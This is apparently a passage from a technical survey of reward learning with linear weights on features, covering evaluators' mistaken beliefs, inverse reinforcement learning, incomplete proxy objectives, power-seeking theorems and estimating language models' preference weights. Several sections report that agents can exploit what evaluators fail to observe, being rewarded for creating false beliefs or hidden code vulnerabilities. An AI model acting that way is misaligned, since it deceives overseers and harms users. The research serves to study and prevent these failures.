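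Suppose the evaluator skimmed the fourth story and missed a frightening scene. The story's true strengths are 1, 2, 0 and 0, so by the evaluator's own weights it is worth 2, not 4. A system that accounts for what the evaluator missed will value the story correctly. A system built on the assumption that evaluators see everything has to fit its weights to a frightening story that scored 4. The only weights that fit all four scores are about −1.33, 2.67, 1.67 and −1.67, and all of them are wrong, including the weight on length.

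Evaluators often compare outputs instead of scoring them, and Lang and Forré extend the theory to these comparisons. Under the standard formula for reward models, this evaluator would prefer the fourth story to the second about 95% of the time. From that rate we can infer the gap of 3 between their scores, but not the scores themselves. The gaps don't determine the weights in this example, because each story's strengths add up to 2. Adding 1 to every weight therefore raises every score by 2 and leaves the gaps unchanged. Comparing these stories with one whose strengths add up to a different total would remove this ambiguity.

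### A vulnerability that the evaluator never notices

Even perfect knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs may not be enough. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, the evaluator judges code and fails to detect a vulnerability. Suppose working code has a weight of 2, vulnerabilities have an unknown weight v, and the evaluator scores three programs.

| Program | Works | Vulnerable | Believed vulnerable | Feedback | True value |
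|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | No | No | 2 | 2 |
| Second | Yes | Yes | No | 2 | 2 + v |
| Third | No | No | No | 0 | 0 |

The feedback doesn't depend on v, because the evaluator never believes that a program is vulnerable. Weights of −5 and +5 both fit the data, and a system that settled on +5 would put vulnerabilities into its code on purpose. A system that assumed the evaluator saw everything would infer that v is 0, since the first two programs got the same score. Modelling the evaluator's beliefs at least shows that v is unknown.

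The general result describes how much the feedback leaves open. Let E be the function that turns a list of weights into the feedback those weights would produce, and let Λ be the function that turns the same list into true values. The kernel of E, written ker E, contains every change to the weights that leaves all the feedback the same. If W is the linear space of weights that the evaluator might have, the remaining ambiguity is

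Λ(ker E ∩ W)

It consists of all the differences in value that come from permissible weight changes the feedback can't detect. In the code example, changing v affects the value of the second program but not the feedback.

The ambiguity disappears if every permissible change that preserves the feedback also preserves the values. Lang and Forré call a model with this property complete. A complete model doesn't have to determine every weight. For example, if data could never leave the store without an outsider reading it, nobody would need to know how the weight of −5 was divided between the two events.

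When W contains every possible list of weights, completeness can be checked by testing whether the list of true strengths for each course of events can be built by adding multiples of lists of believed strengths. If it can, the same calculation on the feedback gives the true value. For example, the true list for the skimmed story is the believed list for the first story, minus that for the second, plus 1.5 times that for the fourth, so its value is −3 − 1 + 1.5 × 4 = 2. This matches the earlier answer without using the weights.

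Lang and Forré show that one more observation can remove the ambiguity about vulnerabilities. If the evaluator sees a working program, believes it is vulnerable and gives it −3, then v must be −5. This holds even if the program is actually safe, because the feedback depends only on what the evaluator believes. Background knowledge can also help by making W smaller. If designers know that a vulnerability counts the same in every file, feedback on files the evaluator can check also determines the weight for files they can't.

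The theory also suggests a way to handle judges who reward replies because they believe them. We can treat "true" as a feature, with g(x) equal to 1 when the judge believes the reply and 0 otherwise. The rewards then imply a weight of 1 on truth. If the system applies this weight to its own beliefs instead of the judge's, it will prefer true replies even when the judge is mistaken. This works only if the system keeps its own beliefs separate from the judge's.

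### When the system has different features

So far, the system has used the evaluator's features. If it uses its own features instead, it needs its own versions of both lists, f̂(x) for what happened and ĝ(x) for what the evaluator believes. Lang and Forré say the system's model covers the evaluator's if, for any weights the evaluator might have, some weights on the system's features give the same values and the same feedback.

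If the system's model covers the evaluator's and is also complete, the system can learn the right values from the feedback by choosing any weights ŵ for which ŵ · ĝ(x) always equals the feedback. At least one such set of weights gives the right values because the model covers the evaluator's, and all the others give the same values because the model is complete.

A linear ontology translation is one way to achieve covering. It requires each of the evaluator's features to be a weighted sum of the system's features. If M is the matrix, or table, of numbers in these sums, then f(x) = M f̂(x). The same matrix must also translate the evaluator's beliefs, so that g(x) = M ĝ(x). Substituting these into the formulas for value and feedback gives

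V(x) = w · M f̂(x) = (Mᵀw) · f̂(x)

F(x) = w · M ĝ(x) = (Mᵀw) · ĝ(x)

The matrix M converts the system's features into the evaluator's. Its transpose Mᵀ, which is M with its rows and columns exchanged, converts the evaluator's weights w into weights Mᵀw on the system's features. These weights reproduce both the evaluator's values and their feedback.

Suppose the assistant has features for exposed phone numbers and exposed medical files, but none for "private data exposed". The user cares about exposure and embarrassment, each of which is a weighted sum of the assistant's features.

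| User's feature | User's weight | Phone number exposed | Medical file exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data exposed | −5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Embarrassment caused | −2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Assistant's weight** | | **−1** | **−6** |

To find the assistant's weight on exposed medical files, we multiply each number in that column by the user's weight and add the results, which gives −5 × 1 + (−2) × 0.5 = −6.

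If a translation exists and the assistant's model is complete, fitting weights to the feedback is enough without M, even if nobody has found "private data exposed" among the assistant's features. The assistant still needs ĝ(x), a description of the user's beliefs in terms of the assistant's features. De Blanc's procedure differs in that it requires a search for the map before any utilities can be transferred.

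### Why covering is not enough

Adding features to a system's model makes the model more likely to cover the evaluator's, but it can also make the feedback less informative. Lang and Forré give an example in a gridworld, a toy environment where an agent moves between squares. The richer model covers the evaluator's but leaves more ambiguity.

The assistant has the same problem with the two parts of "private data exposed". If the user counts data as exposed only when an outsider reads it, a model that uses the user's single feature gives plan C no penalty.

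The assistant's model has one feature for data leaving the store and another for an outsider reading it. It covers the user's model, because a weight of 0 on the first and −5 on the second gives the right values and feedback. But if the user has always believed that both events happened or that neither did, the feedback determines only the sum of the two weights, so the assistant can't tell whether plan C is acceptable.

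If a small model omits something the evaluator cares about, no amount of feedback can produce the right weights. A large model may contain the right weights along with many wrong ones that fit the feedback equally well. If a network has 4,000 internal quantities, determining all their weights takes at least 4,000 examples about which the evaluator's beliefs differ sufficiently. Completeness can require fewer examples, since some differences in the weights may never affect a value.

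The usual way of training reward models has a different fault, which Lang and Forré describe as using a model that fails to cover the evaluator's model. This model treats what happened and what the evaluator believes happened as the same thing, so any weights that fit the feedback must give each course of events a value equal to its feedback. It can cover the evaluator's model only if the feedback always matches the evaluator's true values.

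### Using a foundation model to represent beliefs

Nobody can list everything an evaluator believes about a long piece of work. Lang and Forré propose using a foundation model instead, a large network trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. The model's internal activity would represent what happened, and that of an adapted version of the model would represent what the evaluator believes. Developers would then train a linear probe, a weighted sum of the internal activity, to predict the evaluator's feedback from the representation of the evaluator's beliefs. They would apply the same weights to the representation of what happened to evaluate what the system did.

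For instance, the foundation model might recognise a vulnerability that the evaluator missed. If the evaluator noticed vulnerabilities in other programs and marked those programs down, the probe would have learned a negative weight on vulnerabilities. Applying that weight to the model's own understanding of the code would then penalise the missed vulnerability too.

The translation works only if what people care about is a roughly linear function of the model's internal activity. Lang and Forré draw an analogy with sparse autoencoders. If the features a sparse autoencoder finds matched the evaluator's concepts, the step from activity to features would act as the linear map M. The analogy isn't exact, because a sparse autoencoder sets many of its features to zero, which a linear map wouldn't do. It also depends on how reliable the features are.

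The requirement that one matrix translate both lists could be harder to meet. A model might represent "this code is vulnerable" with one pattern of activity and "the evaluator thinks this code is vulnerable" with an unrelated one. The probe would then learn a weight for the second pattern, and that weight would have no effect when only the first was present. Developers would therefore have to adapt the model so that it represents the evaluator's beliefs the same way it represents its own, rather than as facts about the evaluator.

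Lang and Forré call the proposal preliminary. They haven't tested whether foundation models contain a suitable linear translation, or whether an adapted model can reproduce an evaluator's beliefs well enough for the weights to transfer.

### Linear in which features?

Lang and Forré give a formal version of the model whose only feature is "goodness". The true strength of this feature is the value of what happened, and its believed strength is the evaluator's feedback:

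f(x) = V(x), g(x) = F(x), w = 1

This model fits any values and any feedback. It is even complete if at least one score isn't zero, because that score determines its only weight. But a system could use the model only if it already knew how good everything was, which is what it was trying to learn.

In the one-feature model, the matrix M has one row, which is the list of weights the system needs. For an evaluator with fixed values, the total value must therefore be a weighted sum of the system's features, even if the individual human concepts are not. The same weights must also turn the system's description of the evaluator's beliefs into the feedback. The assumptions of linear value and linear translation thus reduce to one assumption about the system's own features.

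This is still a demanding assumption. If a user minds exposure only when it happens without consent, the assistant needs a feature for that combination. A large network may have one, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

The theory also assumes that each of the person's features has a true strength in every course of events. The pointers problem gives a reason to doubt this for features like the happiness of ghosts.

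### When the system misjudges the evaluator's beliefs

If the system's estimate of the evaluator's beliefs is wrong, it can learn the wrong weights. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a working program is vulnerable, and scores it 2 + 0.5 × (−5) = −0.5. If the system estimates that the evaluator put the chance at 100%, it will infer a weight of −2.5 on vulnerabilities. If it estimates 25%, it will infer −10. More feedback of the same kind won't correct either mistake.

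*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, an earlier proposal, also recommends modelling what annotators know and how well they judge, by adjusting the standard formula that connects hidden scores to choices. This is meant to complement other remedies, such as asking annotators only easy questions or giving them an AI assistant.

A record of what the evaluator saw may not be enough to reconstruct their beliefs, which may include expectations about what will happen next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which people's preferences depended on what they believed the agent could do. In its model, someone who compares two unfinished courses of action imagines how the agent would continue each one. For example, a person might prefer a narrow mountain road if they think the driver is an expert and a motorway if they think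 the driver is a beginner, even if both drivers have done the same things so far.

Lang and Forré call for an approximate version of their theory, which would show how much harm small errors do. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, prove bounds for a related problem in which the learning system is the one that can't observe everything. It uses a learned model, which may be wrong, to estimate hidden facts, such as a user's goals, from what it observes. Errors in this model cause errors in the estimates, which distort the features of the options that people compare, and this in turn distorts the weights.

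The bound on the error in the weights has three parts. The first shrinks as people make more comparisons. The second comes from errors in the learned model, so more comparisons don't remove it. The third comes from a correction that keeps the calculation stable when the data contain little information about some of the weights.

Errors in the estimates could also build up over time, since each estimate starts from the previous one. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that the expected error stays bounded if

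α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

Here κ_P measures how similar the next-state probabilities are across current states, and κ_Φ measures how similar the observations from different states are. Both lie between 0 and 1. When κ_P is high, the past soon stops mattering, so old errors fade. If κ_P is 0.8 and κ_Φ is 0.5, then α is 0.5, and the limit on the accumulated error is at most twice the single-step limit. If both are 0.5, α is 1.25 and the guarantee no longer applies. The theorem doesn't cover errors about an evaluator's beliefs, but it suggests such errors could matter more in long tasks, where each belief builds on the last.

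The system being evaluated can also influence what the evaluator believes. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) defines evaluation error as the expected score that evaluators give a system's behaviour minus the score it would get if they saw everything. If v is −5, the program with the hidden vulnerability has an evaluator's score of 2 and a true value of −3, so the error is 5. The paper builds on a 2024 result by Lang and colleagues, who showed that an agent can exploit what evaluators don't see to get a higher score than it deserves. Training on such scores can therefore reward a system for creating false beliefs, and a model of the evaluator that was accurate before this training may not be accurate afterwards.

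## Linear rewards over features chosen by designers

In the early experiments on weighted features, the designers chose the features and the system learned only the weights, so nobody had to translate between two sets of concepts. This approach worked well when the list of features was complete, so later research concentrated on incomplete lists.

### Inferring weights from behaviour

Reinforcement learning finds the best behaviour for a given reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would make observed behaviour the best. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) gave methods for doing this. If there are only a few possible states, each state can have its own reward. If there are too many for that, the reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w·f(s). Shi and Knox report that Ng and Russell considered this form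 necessary for computation and usually sufficient, since designers can put any nonlinearity into the features.

Ng and Russell's main difficulty was that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes all actions equally good. As a rule of thumb, they preferred rewards under which the observed behaviour scored much higher than the alternatives.

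Observing more behaviour doesn't always narrow the range of possible weights. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) sampled 200 layouts of a gridworld and worked out which weights fitted all of each layout's optimal demonstrations. Some layouts left a small region of possible weights and others a large one. The difference came from the trade-offs each layout forced the demonstrator to make, not from the amount of feedback.

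### Matching an expert's totals

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the problem by looking for good behaviour instead of the true weights. Their main example was highway driving, which involves trading off speed, distance from other cars, choice of lane and more. Although both researchers could drive, neither believed he could write down the right weights for driving well.

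A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. Abbeel and Ng describe a policy π by its feature expectations, the total amount of each feature it can expect to accumulate:

μ(π) = E[f(s₀) + γ·f(s₁) + γ²·f(s₂) + …]

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less. Since the reward is a weighted sum of features, the policy's expected total reward is w·μ(π). Now suppose that the distance between the learner's totals and the expert's is at most ε. For any list of weights whose length ‖w‖ is at most 1,

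|w·μ(learner) − w·μ(expert)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(learner) − μ(expert)‖ ≤ ε

The first step holds because the inner product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The learner therefore does about as well as the expert, even if nobody finds out the expert's weights.

To find such a policy, the algorithm looks for the weights that give the expert the largest advantage over every policy found so far. It then trains a new policy to maximize reward under those weights, and repeats both steps until no weights give the expert an advantage greater than ε. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

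To test the algorithm, one of them drove for two minutes in a simulator in each of five styles, some of them deliberately terrible. The algorithm had 15 features, covering the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. It learned to imitate all five styles. These are the results for four of them:

| Driving style | Expert's time in collision | Learner's time in collision | Weight on collisions |
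|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid other cars | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 |
| Drive off-road, returning to hit cars in the right lane | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.108 |
| Stay in the middle lane and ignore other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.009 |

The expert spent the same amount of time in collisions in the last two styles, but the weight on collisions was more than ten times as large for the style that sought them out. These weights describe the drivers' aims well, although the theory guarantees only that the totals will match.

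The guarantee also covers only the features on the list. Suppose an assistant learns from a clerk who meets 90% of requests, spends two hours on each and never exposes private data. If the only features are requests met and hours spent, the assistant can match the clerk on both while exposing private data every time. With weights of +3 for each request met, −0.5 for each hour and −5 for each exposure of private data, the clerk averages 1.7 points per request and the assistant −3.3.

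Abbeel and Ng point out that when the features don't quite capture the true reward, the loss in performance is at most proportional to the largest amount that the missing part can contribute in any state. This bound is small if the features leave out a driver's slight preference for scenic roads, but large if they leave out the importance of not hitting pedestrians.

Later methods mostly kept the linear reward but allowed for mistakes by the demonstrator. They assume that people choose a course of action with probability proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. Studies of robot learning still used this assumption in 2026. The standard formula for reward models makes a similar assumption about how people choose between options in comparisons.

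### Stated weights as evidence

A designer who writes down the weights can also leave something out. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps that contain only these kinds of terrain. After deployment, the robot encounters lava. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in the tests, so the weight lava has in its reward is arbitrary. If that weight is zero, the robot will drive through lava whenever that is the shortest route.

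Their remedy is for the robot to treat the stated weights as evidence about what the designer wants. They assume that designers tend to choose weights that work well in the environment they have in mind:

P(stated weights given true weights w) ∝ e^(β·w·μ)

Here μ is the list of feature totals that the stated weights would produce in training, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing weights. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the probable true weights from the stated ones. It becomes confident about the weight for grass but remains uncertain about the weight for lava, because the total for lava is always zero in training and the stated weights therefore provide no information about lava's true weight.

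Uncertainty alone would not keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose reaching the target adds 10 to the reward and each step subtracts 1. The direct route takes four steps and crosses one square of lava, and the detour takes eight steps.

| Weight on lava | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −4 | 2 |
| 0 | 6 | 2 |
| +10 | 16 | 2 |
| **Average** | **6** | **2** |
| **Worst case** | **−4** | **2** |

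A robot that maximises the average reward over the plausible weights takes the direct route, just as it would if it knew the weight on lava was zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case among those weights, so it takes the detour.

In the experiments, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. Robots that used this method entered the lava much less often than robots that took the stated weights literally. The method also helped when the robot had no lava feature and saw only 50 numbers from its sensors. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot was misled when the classifier labelled lava as the target. The robot that used the method had to make a harder inference, because the behaviour it reasoned from depended on the labels, which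 are not a linear function of the sensor readings.

The method can also handle two features that always occurred together in training, such as data leaving the store and an outsider reading it. In one test, two sensors had always agreed about the terrain until the robot reached squares that one sensor identified as the target and the other as grass. The robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

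The drawback is that the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including things its designer would have loved, such as a pot of gold. Worst-case planning also depends on what counts as zero for each feature. Subtracting the same amount from a feature in every option changes no decision if the weights are fixed, but when the weights are uncertain, it can change which option has the best worst case. The researchers got the best results by measuring features relative to their averages in training.

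They expected the next step to be asking the designer questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) does this by having the designer compare possible reward functions, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) extends the questions to several environments. Both keep the linear reward and a fixed list of features.

### Optimising an incomplete list

The robot had never encountered lava before, but a list can also omit things that are always present. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove what happens when a system keeps optimising such a list. They make these assumptions:

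- A person cares about several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better.
- Resources are limited, so not every combination of attributes is possible.
- The system gets a fixed objective, or proxy, that increases with some of the attributes and ignores the rest.
- The system keeps improving the proxy towards its highest possible value.

Their first theorem states that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the resources to increase a listed attribute, so the world would not yet have settled.

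That might be harmless if the minimum isn't very bad. The second theorem gives the condition under which every incomplete proxy eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is that, for every level of utility, the possible states with at least that much utility form a bounded region. Roughly, changing the world too far in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable.

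Suppose a person values x + y, and the possible states are those in which eˣ + eʸ is at most 2. Both x and y start at 0. A system that maximizes only x can never raise it above about 0.693, but it can always get a little closer by reducing y. By the time y has fallen to −10, the person's utility is about −9.3, and reducing y further would still increase x. The person's values are a weighted sum, and the system's only error is giving y a weight of 0 instead of 1.

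The condition fails if resources can always be exchanged at the same rate. If the limit were x + y ≤ 0 and the person valued 2x + y, a system that maximized only x could keep making the person better off indefinitely.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a recommender system whose designers care equally about four attributes but list only the two that are easier to measure, leaving out diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system starts with plenty of both omitted attributes.

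| | Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Best possible | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Best for the proxy | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

At first the incomplete list works well, because resources do more good when they go to revenue and engagement, but using it for too long causes harm. The designers could update the list regularly so that it always contains the attributes where more resources would help most. These updates guarantee improvement until the attributes are equally worth improving, as long as the system wastes no resources, changes the world slowly enough and doesn't stop people from updating the list.

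Another remedy is to keep all the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain on the proxy is a real gain. But it is hard to keep a system from affecting many things that nobody has listed.

### Rewarding a means as an end

Adding a feature that doesn't belong on the list can be just as harmful. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a small reward for something useful only as a means can ruin an agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent earns 100 points for reaching a goal, but must then spend about 1,000 uneventful steps before it can reach it again. Its average reward is about 0.1 points per step. If the designers also give it 5 points for every step it spends at a useful halfway point, it will earn more by staying there forever.

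There is a safe way to reward progress. Designers can give each state a potential, Φ, and reward only changes in it:

R′ = R + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

The agent gains nothing by staying at the halfway point, and the best policy under the new reward is also the best under the old one. In *VRAIL*, Kim, Jang and Han (2025) learn the potential from features and compare a linear version, with one weight per feature, to a quadratic version that adds weights for pairs of features. They test both on a simple game in which a taxi picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. They use 19 features and run each method ten times.

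| Method | Runs that succeeded | Training epochs to reach a reward of −10 | Training epochs to reach a reward of +5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learned potential | 8 of 10 | 600 | 718 |
| Linear | 10 of 10 | 614 | 736 |
| Quadratic | 9 of 10 | 538 | 660 |

With ten runs each, the differences in success could easily be due to chance. The quadratic version learned about 10% faster than the linear one, probably because the value of being in a particular column depends on where the passenger is. But it needs a 19 × 19 table of weights instead of 19 weights, and the table is harder to interpret.

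In the linear version, the largest weight was on having the passenger in the taxi. Kim and colleagues fitted the weights to the agent's expected future reward, so the weights show which features are signs of progress. The large weight doesn't mean that the agent values having a passenger for its own sake.

### Teaching a robot a missing feature

If a robot could tell that its list of features was incomplete, it could ask for the missing one. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) describes a method for a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee. If a person pushes the arm away as it passes over a laptop, the robot checks whether any weights on its existing features would explain the push. If none would, it concludes that a feature is missing.

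The robot then asks for "feature traces". To teach it about the laptop, the person moves the arm from directly above the laptop to a comfortable distance, several times and in different directions. The feature should decrease along each trace, so every pair of points on a trace provides a comparison. Ten traces of 39 points each give 7,410 comparisons, and matching up the starting points and end points adds another 90. A neural network learns the feature from these comparisons. The robot adds the feature to its list with a weight of 0, then uses the original correction to update the weight.

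The researchers tested the method on three tasks. In each, the robot knew one relevant feature and one irrelevant feature but lacked a second relevant one. They compared the method with a neural network that learned the reward from full demonstrations and also had access to the known features. The method came closer to the true reward with every amount of data they tried, even though the demonstrations contained more points than the traces.

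In a study, 12 people gave traces in a simulator, and the features learned from them were much closer in quality to features taught by experts than to random ones. The rewards learned with these features were still better than rewards learned from demonstrations, even though the demonstrations came from experts using a real robot. But nearly all the participants were young men, all had a technical background, and the researchers told them which features to teach. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that people may not know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort.

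A later paper, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), extends the method to robots that start with no features. The extended method usually did better than learning from demonstrations alone, but the results were less clear when novices taught the features in simulation.

More recent work tries to make corrections less ambiguous. A push that moves the arm away from a laptop may also move it closer to the table and tilt the cup. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) lets people move the laptop instead. The robot's path stays the same, so the correction can only be about the laptop.

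Demonstrations have a related ambiguity. If the arm passes the laptop at a different distance each time, the person may not care about the distance or may not have been paying attention to it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, represent this by giving each feature both a weight w and a level of attention β:

P(demonstration) ∝ e^(β₁w₁f₁ + β₂w₂f₂ + …)

The demonstrations depend only on the product of β and w, so they can't show which of the two is close to zero. Dietrich and List draw the same distinction between a feature with no weight and a feature that isn't salient. The robot looks for features that vary unusually widely between demonstrations, flags them as uncertain, and requests new demonstrations that take them into account. In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, the robot recovered the reward better with these targeted requests than with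 random ones. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) detects uncertain features the same way but has people compare options instead of giving more demonstrations.

Sometimes the feature is on the list but its importance depends on context. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) adjusts each feature's strength to the context before applying the weights. The assistant could then keep its weight of −5 and still ignore exposures that the user has agreed to, but it would have to learn how each feature depends on context.

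### Editing the list in words

Language models let people correct the list of features by talking to the robot. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to identify the parts of a situation that are irrelevant to an instruction, then penalises the learned reward for depending on them. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces a system called FLEX, which edits the list itself. If someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX can add the distance to the laptop as a feature, generalise it to all electronics, and remove an irrelevant feature such as the distance to a bowl. It still learns the weights from demonstrations.

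The researchers compared FLEX with three alternatives in simple navigation tasks, scoring behaviour from 0 (the worst possible) to 1 (the best).

| Method | Only generalising needed | All three edits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Only adds features | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Starts with a long list and removes features | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Asks a language model for a whole new list | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| FLEX | 0.91 | 0.99 |

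All the methods used GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, so a newer model might do better when asked for the whole list at once. The 12 participants in a study thought FLEX understood their intentions better than the methods that only add or only remove features. But the researchers gave them common-sense preferences to teach, such as keeping a candle away from paper towels. The researchers say FLEX fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. It also ignores what a correction implies about weights, so "stay even further away from the laptop" has no effect if distance from the laptop is already on the list.

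Removing features is also risky. If FLEX removes one that matters, the list of features becomes incomplete in the way Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell warn about.

### What most weightings favour

The choice of features can affect behaviour even before anyone chooses the weights. AI safety researchers have proved theorems about when agents tend to seek power, meaning they keep more options open. The theorems don't assume a particular goal. The researchers take a reward function, rearrange which outcomes get which rewards, and count how many rearrangements make a given action best.

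In a small gridworld, an agent starts on an empty square and can go left, where there are two end squares, or right, where there are three. If every end square has its own reward, the general theorem guarantees only that going right is best for at least half of the rearrangements of the rewards.

Now suppose the reward depends only on the shape on each square. The end squares on the left both have triangles, and the end squares on the right include a circle and a star. The agent maximizes its long-run average reward, so it goes to the shape with the largest weight and stays there. There are six ways to assign the weights 3, 1 and −2 to the three shapes.

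| Triangle | Circle | Star | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | −2 | Left |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | Left |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | Right |
| −2 | 3 | 1 | Right |
| 1 | −2 | 3 | Right |
| −2 | 1 | 3 | Right |

Going right is best in four of the six cases, or two thirds. The tendency is stronger than the general guarantee because there are twice as many shapes on the right. Choosing different features can weaken it. If the only features were "alive" and "dead", swapping their weights would reverse the agent's preference, so half of the weightings would favour survival, even if a living agent could reach many more outcomes.

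The tendency can also disappear if all the weights are negative. With weights of −1, −2 and −3, every shape is worse than the empty starting square, which scores 0. If the agent can stay there, it will in all six cases. Similarly, if the reward for an agent in a strategy game puts a negative weight on every resource it holds at the end, the agent will throw its resources away and will have no reason to avoid losing. If even one resource has a positive weight, the agent has a reason to stay in the game and collect as much of that resource as it can.

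Some features don't allow this kind of counting. Suppose the features are a square's two coordinates, and the agent can end up at (−1, −1) on the left or (1, 1) on the right. The agent goes right if the sum of the two weights is positive and left if it is negative, so swapping the weights never changes which side is better.

These results count possible weightings and don't estimate how likely designers are to choose each one. A designer who wants a useful robot will rarely make every weight negative. The results also describe the best behaviour under a given reward function, and a system trained on that function may not end up valuing what the function rewards.

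## Weights estimated from language models' choices

Researchers can ask a language model to choose between options, such as two hotel rooms, and use its choices to estimate how much weight it gives each feature, such as a harbour view. They can also test whether the model chooses as if it added up the weighted features of each option. The results describe values the model already has, which may differ from those its developers intended.

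### Conjoint analysis

Conjoint analysis is a way of estimating weights from choices that researchers first used on people. They describe every option with the same list of attributes, set the attributes at random, and record which option of each pair the model picks. Then they fit a weight to each attribute, often with this formula:

log(P(A) / P(B)) = b + w₁·d₁ + … + wₙ·dₙ

P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities of picking options A and B. Each d is the amount of an attribute in A minus the amount in B, and b measures any tendency to pick the first option regardless of its content. Without b, this is the standard formula for reward models, with a weighted sum as the hidden score. Setting the attributes at random stops them from always occurring together, as the two halves of "private data exposed" did.

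In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) applied the method to hotel bookings. Their rooms differed in seven attributes, including view, floor, cancellation terms and price, which gave 480 possible rooms. They paired these at random into 240 choices and asked each model to choose on a user's behalf. Dividing an attribute's weight by the weight on price gives the amount the model would pay for it. If a harbour view adds 0.6 to the log-odds of choosing a room and each extra HK$100 subtracts 0.2, the model would pay HK$300 for the view.

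The choices of GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini-3.1-Pro yielded interpretable weights, which generally implied a higher willingness to pay than a study of real hotel guests had found. Smaller models' choices did not, because of problems such as always choosing the first room, apparently preferring higher prices, and making choices that the formula explained poorly. Fitting a formula always produces weights, so researchers have to check that the weights predict something.

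### How well a weighted sum predicts choices

Freedman and Toni (2026) ran the most direct test in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*. They asked GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B to choose between two drugs, two policies or two software products. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, such as a drug's efficacy and safety, and each was better than the other on at least one. For each model and type of option, they fitted weights to the model's choices on 400 pairs and used them to predict its choices on 100 new pairs. They also tried simpler and more complex rules.

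| Rule | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Pick the option that is better on more attributes | 63.4% |
| Add up the attributes with equal weights | 69.2% |
| Add up the attributes with fitted weights | 80.4% |
| The same, with separate weights for one-step and two-step differences | 80.5% |
| A separate estimate for each combination of differences | 80.6% |

The fitted weights clearly matter, and the last rule, which doesn't have to be additive, barely improves on them. But that rule had little data from which to improve on them, because the training problems included, on average, fewer than two examples of each of the 232 possible combinations of differences (counting mirror images once). Where data were scarce, the rule defaulted to the additive prediction.

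All these rules also use only the differences between the options. None of them could represent efficacy mattering less when both drugs are unsafe, because two unsafe drugs and two safe drugs both have a safety difference of zero. Separability rules out this kind of dependence, so the comparison assumes separability instead of testing it.

Some indirect evidence suggests that such effects are small. Freedman and Toni presented each problem twelve times, varying the order of the attributes and options, and two answers to the same problem agreed 73.3% of the time. At that level of agreement, a rule that always gave the same answer to the same problem could predict at most about 84% of the answers, however complex it was. The weighted sum is close to this limit. It could still get the probabilities wrong while correctly predicting which option is chosen most often.

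The results also held when the models chose between hospital cybersecurity plans with six attributes. The fitted weights predicted 84.7% of GPT-5-mini's new choices and 89.0% of Qwen3-14B's. But these are small models and artificial problems, and a table of labelled attributes is likely to lead a model to weigh them.

### Asking models for their weights

It would be quicker to ask a model for its weights. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether the answers are accurate by first giving models weights they couldn't guess. They invented 100 agents who each made one type of decision, such as Macbeth, who was buying a condo. Each type of decision involved five attributes, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and +100 for each, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

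They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each agent, without showing the models the agents' weights. Afterwards they estimated the weights the models were using from 5,000 new choices, and asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they weighed each attribute.

| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
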